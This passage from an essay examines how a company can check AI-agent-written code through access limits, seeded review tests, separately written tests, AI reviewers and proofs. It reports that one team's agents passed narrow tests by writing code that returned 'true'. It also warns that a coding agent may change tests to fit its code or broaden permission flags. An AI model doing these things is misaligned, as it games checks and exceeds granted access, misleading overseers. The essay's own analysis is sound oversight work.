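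To measure performance after the fiftieth case, the researchers would place five seeded grants at random among the first 50 requests and five among the last 50. Each group of 20 people would make 100 judgements about seeded grants in each half. A fall from 80 detections to 60 would be hard to explain by chance, even allowing for several judgements coming from the same person. The researchers should also record the time per review, because if it fell along with detections, people would probably be skimming.

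False alarms matter more in practice than in the test, because over-broad grants should be rarer. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of over-broad grants and wrongly refuse 5% of good requests. Among 1,000 real requests with 10 over-broad grants, they would catch 8 and refuse about 50 good ones, so only about one refusal in seven would be justified. If each mistaken refusal took ten minutes to sort out, all of them would take more than eight hours, and people might start to distrust the refusals.

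People may also look harder when they know that one request in ten is bad. After adopting a screen, the company could occasionally add a seeded request to the real queue and set the system never to apply it, even if somebody approves it. A few a year wouldn't be enough to measure a detection rate, but each one that a reviewer misses would reveal a kind of grant that the screen doesn't make clear.

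## Checking the code inside the limits

Even if the company has narrowed the export's access, tested the boundary and reviewed the scope, the 3,000 lines of code inside that boundary can still do harm using only the access it allows.

### What can still go wrong

The most likely fault is a wrong result. If the converter adds a €500 credit note to the month's total instead of subtracting it, the total will be €1,000 too high, and limiting what the code can reach won't prevent that.

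The converter can also damage data it must be able to change. It needs to write to the folder of monthly copies. If it names each copy by month without the year, next March's copy will replace this March's.

Poor maintainability costs money later. Suppose the agent wrote the company's rounding rule into the code in four places. When the rule changes, the next agent may find only three of them, and two columns of the spreadsheet will differ by a few cents. Willison quotes the programmer James Shore's calculation that if a team doubles its output, and each piece of that output costs twice as much to maintain, its maintenance costs quadruple.

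Some code that an agent writes runs later with more access than the agent had. This includes build scripts and the script that starts the converter on the bookkeeper's laptop, because that script contains Deno's permission flags. If the agent shortens "--allow-read=invoices,rates.json" to "--allow-read", a change to one line in a diff of thousands, the converter can read the whole disk, including the payroll files.

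*What I'd audit on an AI-built SaaS before its first paying customer* (Barlow, 2026) describes a real fault in a program that was supposed to have access to all the records involved. Two weeks after the AI-built product launched, one customer read another customer's data. The model had written 14 functions that answered requests, and 13 of them checked that the data belonged to the customer asking for it. The fourteenth lacked this check, but a reviewer missed the problem because the function looked just like the others, and all the tests passed.

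### Where to spend the saved hours

People should read in full the code that holds power, and anything else the agent wrote that will later run with more power or decide what other code may do. In the Joe-E version of the export, the code that holds power came to about 200 lines, and the launch script, build script and settings files might add 50. At 200 lines an hour, reading these would take an hour and a quarter, compared with 15 hours for all the code.

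The company should test most of the rest against written requirements, which the bookkeeper can confirm without reading code:

- every invoice and credit note appears in the spreadsheet exactly once
- credit notes lower the total
- each amount uses the exchange rate for its own date
- the export never replaces a copy from another month

Writing these down and working through a past month by hand might take six hours, which would still save the company almost eight. Some requirements are hard to test, such as a rule for when a client pays one invoice in two currencies, which might happen once a year. Reading the few lines that handle it may be quicker than inventing enough test cases.

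The company may decide not to read the remaining code at all, such as the part that sets column widths. It should first write down the conditions for leaving code unread, because a tired reviewer can easily find a reason why the next file doesn't matter.

### When to leave code unread

Several programmers have published their own conditions. In *Vibe Coding Design Study*, ezyang (2026) responds to a question about a log viewer containing JavaScript that hardly anyone on the project could review, and says the decision should depend on the stakes. Signs of high stakes include irreversible actions, many users, money, private data, and code that runs automatically. Low-stakes code is disposable or for personal use, has output that is easy to verify, or is trivial to roll back.

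The invoice export has signs of both high and low stakes. It handles money and private data, but the bookkeeper can check its output, and the company can easily go back to an older version. ezyang expects such mixtures and recommends focusing effort on the high-stakes parts, or redesigning the program so that less is at stake.

In *Software 2.0*, Stannard says he rarely reads the code of a program that splits shell commands into their parts. He gives three reasons: the program has one narrow job, it is quick to verify, and he soon learns of its mistakes because he also runs the main product that uses it. Tests run thousands of sample commands through the program in under a minute, and every mistake found in use is added to the samples.

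These are good conditions for correctness, but they leave out how much power the program has. The product uses this program to decide which of an agent's commands need a person's approval, so a mistake could let a command run without the approval it needs. Somebody should read the program, under the standard that people read any code a security property depends on.

*Vibe coding in prod*, a talk by an Anthropic researcher, recommends leaving code unread only in "leaf nodes", parts of a program that nothing else depends on, because poor design there can't spread. It says engineers should still understand the core. The speaker describes a 22,000-line change to Anthropic's own training software, written mostly by Claude. People spent days on the requirements, designed inputs and outputs that a human could easily check, and ran stress tests. The speaker was confident about security partly because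 the system ran entirely offline.

It is sensible to tolerate messy code in leaf nodes, the parts of a program that nothing else depends on, but a leaf can still have significant access. For example, the button that deletes a customer's account may be a leaf. A team should therefore leave a part unread only if it is a leaf and has no significant access.

StrongDM, whose software manages who can use which of a company's services, has the most radical published rule: "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). Early on, the team's agents passed narrow tests by writing code that just returned "true". The team now tests with scenarios that describe what a user does and should get, and keeps them outside the codebase. The scenarios run thousands of times an hour against imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs, and an AI model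 judges what share of the runs would satisfy the user.

In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) found the hidden scenarios fascinating but said security software was the last thing he would have expected anyone to build from unreviewed code. McCarthy's announcement gives no defect rate. It suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, a cost Willison thought would make the method far less interesting.

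Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects on grounds of accountability. Existing law assumes that a person looked at the work, but at StrongDM no person read the code, wrote the tests that validated it or built the imitation services.

Other critics think reading the code is worth the time. Manton (2026) reads everything AI helps to write and says in *Read the code* that skimming it takes hardly any time. antirez, the creator of the database Redis, replies that nobody can review 5,000 lines a day, and that programmers should control the design and spend their time on testing and new ideas. At 400 lines an hour, 5,000 lines would take 12.5 hours, so the two may disagree partly because they have different amounts to read. antirez still reads the AI-written code that goes into Redis, out of respect for its users, but considers this mostly pointless.

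In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) calls it "grossly irresponsible" to ship software for other people without looking at the code, but admits that he no longer reads every line of his own production code. He compares agents to another team in a large company, whose service he would use without reading its source. But unlike a team, Claude Code has no reputation to protect. He also worries that each time code he hasn't read works, he becomes more likely to trust a model at the wrong moment.

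Even Stannard says people should read most AI-written code, because ordinary applications involve user data, secrets and connections that are hard to verify without a lot of work. These writers therefore disagree less than one would think from the slogans. All but McCarthy and antirez would leave code unread only where a mistake would do little harm or be easy to detect.

For the export, the company could leave a file unread if it meets all of these conditions:

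- it runs inside a boundary that somebody has tested
- it holds no access of its own, and nothing it produces runs with more power
- somebody would notice a wrong result before it cost money
- the company can undo its effects
- a named person answers for it

The column widths pass. The arithmetic passes only if the bookkeeper really does compare the totals with another record before filing the tax return.

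### Tests, and who writes them

An agent can write tests as quickly as it writes code, but its tests may repeat its mistakes. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this with five models. For each task, they selected the faulty program written by the models whose fault the standard tests exposed least often. The models' tests caught about 14% of these faults when the models wrote them in the same conversation, straight after the faulty code, and 25% when the models started a new conversation and were given only the task description.

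Seeing the code still put the models at a disadvantage when they were asked to reason step by step or to check their own tests. Line coverage, the usual measure of thoroughness, would not have revealed the problem, because both sets of tests ran over 95% of the lines on average for every model. The weaker tests ran the faulty code but often expected the wrong answer. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) likewise found that coverage predicts bug detection only weakly when a model writes tests from faulty code.

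The low rates partly reflect the choice of difficult faults and mostly small models. Stronger models would probably catch more, though it is less clear that they would do equally well with and without the faulty code in view. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) points the same way. When models saw buggy code, only 2.98% of the tests they wrote exposed the bug, and many others confirmed the buggy behaviour as correct. (That figure counts tests, so it isn't comparable with the 14%, which counts faults.)

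The company should therefore have a separate session write the tests from the requirements before any code exists. Konstantinou and colleagues found that even vague descriptions produced better tests than descriptions accompanied by the code. The coding agent shouldn't be able to edit the tests, because it may change them to match its code.

A person still has to check the expected results, as *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also concludes. If a test wrongly expects a credit note to raise the total, the code has to be wrong to pass it. Kindel (2026) writes in *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* that he almost never reads code, but reads test plans more suspiciously than he ever read code. The bookkeeper could work out the correct figures for 20 past invoices, including two credit notes, without seeing what the export produced.

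### AI reviewers

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 real pull requests, each of which had introduced a known defect into an open-source Python project. The best systems found about a third of the defects. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by how useful its comments were would have greatly overestimated how many bugs it caught.

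The best two systems did better on serious defects, finding nearly half of those rated high in severity. Their underlying models were about a year old when the study appeared, so current ones may do better. The scores are also rough, because other AI models, which varied in strictness, judged whether each comment matched the defect. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and not decide alone what to merge.

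A third is impressive because all of these defects had already got past whatever checks the projects used. Similarly, in tests by its developers, Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, found 53.6% of the bugs in a set of 1,000 recent fixes, and human reviewers had missed every one of these bugs. But *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that several leading tools, including Claude Code and Codex, identified only about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. People and AI reviewers seem to notice different things, which is a reason to use both on the code that matters most.

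False alarms are harder to measure. Sashiko's developers estimate its false-alarm rate at under 20%, based on limited manual checks. Kernel developers disagree about whether that is good enough. On the Linux kernel mailing list, in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, one maintainer wanted the rate to fall "a fair bit" before Sashiko emailed its reviews to his part of the project. But pbonzini (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, says that most developers he had talked to found the rate acceptable, and that human reviewers also raise false alarms, in the form of questions.

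Adding a second AI reviewer helps only if it catches faults the first one misses. Two reviewers that each catch a third of the faults will together catch about 56% if their misses are independent, but still only a third if they miss the same faults. The testing experiments show how a model's mistakes can carry over from code to tests, and the same could happen when a model reviews code it wrote.

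Using models from different companies should reduce the overlap, but these studies don't show by how much. In September 2026, Willison and a colleague, Alex Garcia, had three models from Anthropic and OpenAI audit Datasette, Willison's program for publishing data, for security faults. For most of the faults, either Willison or Garcia produced a test that demonstrated the problem and the other produced the fix, so two people examined each one. The models found some very subtle bugs, and the two spent almost a week on the fixes. An AI reviewer that does its job well can therefore create more work for people.

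### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every possible input, which tests can't. The programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A model then writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A separate checker accepts or rejects the proof, so nobody has to trust the model or read its code.

How often models succeed depends heavily on the language. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), GPT-5 succeeded on 76.4% of one set of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, but only 30.7% in Verus, which checks programs in Rust. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best result rose from about 68% to 89% on an easier benchmark, where the program already exists and the model only has to supply missing hints for the proof. The paper adds that this benchmark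 doesn't fully test repairing a specification or working across a whole repository. The 2025 figures predate the strongest current models, which would probably score higher.

When a proof fails, the checker rejects it, so the team knows the program hasn't been verified. The team loses time but doesn't ship the program with a false assurance that it's correct. A 30.7% success rate therefore doesn't mean that the other 69.3% of the programs contain undetected bugs.

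The results also suggest that the models share blind spots. On the easier benchmark, the best model solved 89.2% of the tasks and all the models together solved 96.8%. If the models had failed independently, together they would have solved close to 100%, so some tasks were hard for all of them.

Somebody must still check that the specification captures what the company meant. Suppose it requires every row in the spreadsheet to match an invoice. A program that writes an empty spreadsheet meets that specification, and the checker will accept the proof. Requiring a row for every invoice fixes this, but the specification still doesn't cover credit notes.

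Testing the specification on finished spreadsheets can reveal such gaps. It should accept the one the bookkeeper made by hand and reject copies with a missing invoice, a credit note added instead of subtracted, or last month's rates. This takes less skill than reading a proof, but it reveals only the mistakes somebody thought of. For the export, a proof might be worthwhile for the small function that computes the total, but it would be hard to justify for the roughly 2,500 lines that read files and arrange columns.

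### Do limits solve the easier problem?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still conclude that the company has its priorities wrong. Limits on reach stop the export from stealing the payroll files, which it was never likely to do. The expensive fault will probably be a wrong total in a spreadsheet that the export is supposed to write. On this view, limits on reach are popular because a machine can enforce them, but the expensive faults occur within the access that the code is supposed to have.

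Pereira and colleagues classed 82.8% of the defects they collected as structural, meaning errors in a program's logic, which a sandbox would rarely stop. But their collection comes from bugs that people reported and fixed in open-source libraries. It wasn't designed to include incidents such as stolen passwords or deleted disks, and it counts defects without measuring how much harm each one did. By contrast, the reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected often involved files or secrets outside the project. Both samples are too selective to settle how much harm a sandbox would prevent.

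Barlow's case shows that some faults are inside legitimate access only because somebody granted too much. The fourteenth function could read every customer's records because the program gave all 14 functions access to everything. If each function had received only the records of the customer who was asking, as the servlets in the webmail review received only one user's mailbox, the missing check would have done no harm. But no narrower grant of access would prevent the wrong total.

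The main reply to the objection is that limits cap the damage and free people's attention. They cap only some of the damage, since they keep a fault in the export away from the payroll files but don't limit the cost of an incorrect tax return. The freed attention matters more here. It lets the company spend six hours checking whether credit notes lower the total, which a reviewer would otherwise have little time to do after ruling out theft. This reply fails if the company uses the saved hours to merge more code, which is quite likely given the pressure for output.

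Incident records could show which kind of fault costs more. Osmani quotes figures from the measurement company Faros, including a 31.3% rise in pull requests merged without review, but they don't separate incidents by what the code could access. A useful record of each incident would include what the fault damaged, whether the code needed access to it, what the damage cost, and whether a person had read the code. Investigators would also have to judge whether narrower access could have prevented the harm while still letting the code do its task. To compare risks, they would need to know how many changes people had read and how many they hadn't, including changes that caused no trouble.

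Cost matters more than the number of incidents. Suppose 95 faults inside legitimate access cost $2,000 each and five outside it cost $100,000 each. The five account for 72% of the losses, so a company with those figures should work on its limits first. If the five had cost $5,000 each, they would account for 12% of the losses, and improving its tests would be the better investment.

Incident records from companies that already enforce limits would be misleading. The limits stop many of the faults that reach beyond the code's legitimate access, so nearly all the remaining incidents will fall within that access, and the limits will look unnecessary. The records should therefore include blocked actions, with an estimate of the damage each would have done. The best comparison would come from similar teams that adopted limits at different times, with their losses recorded before and after.
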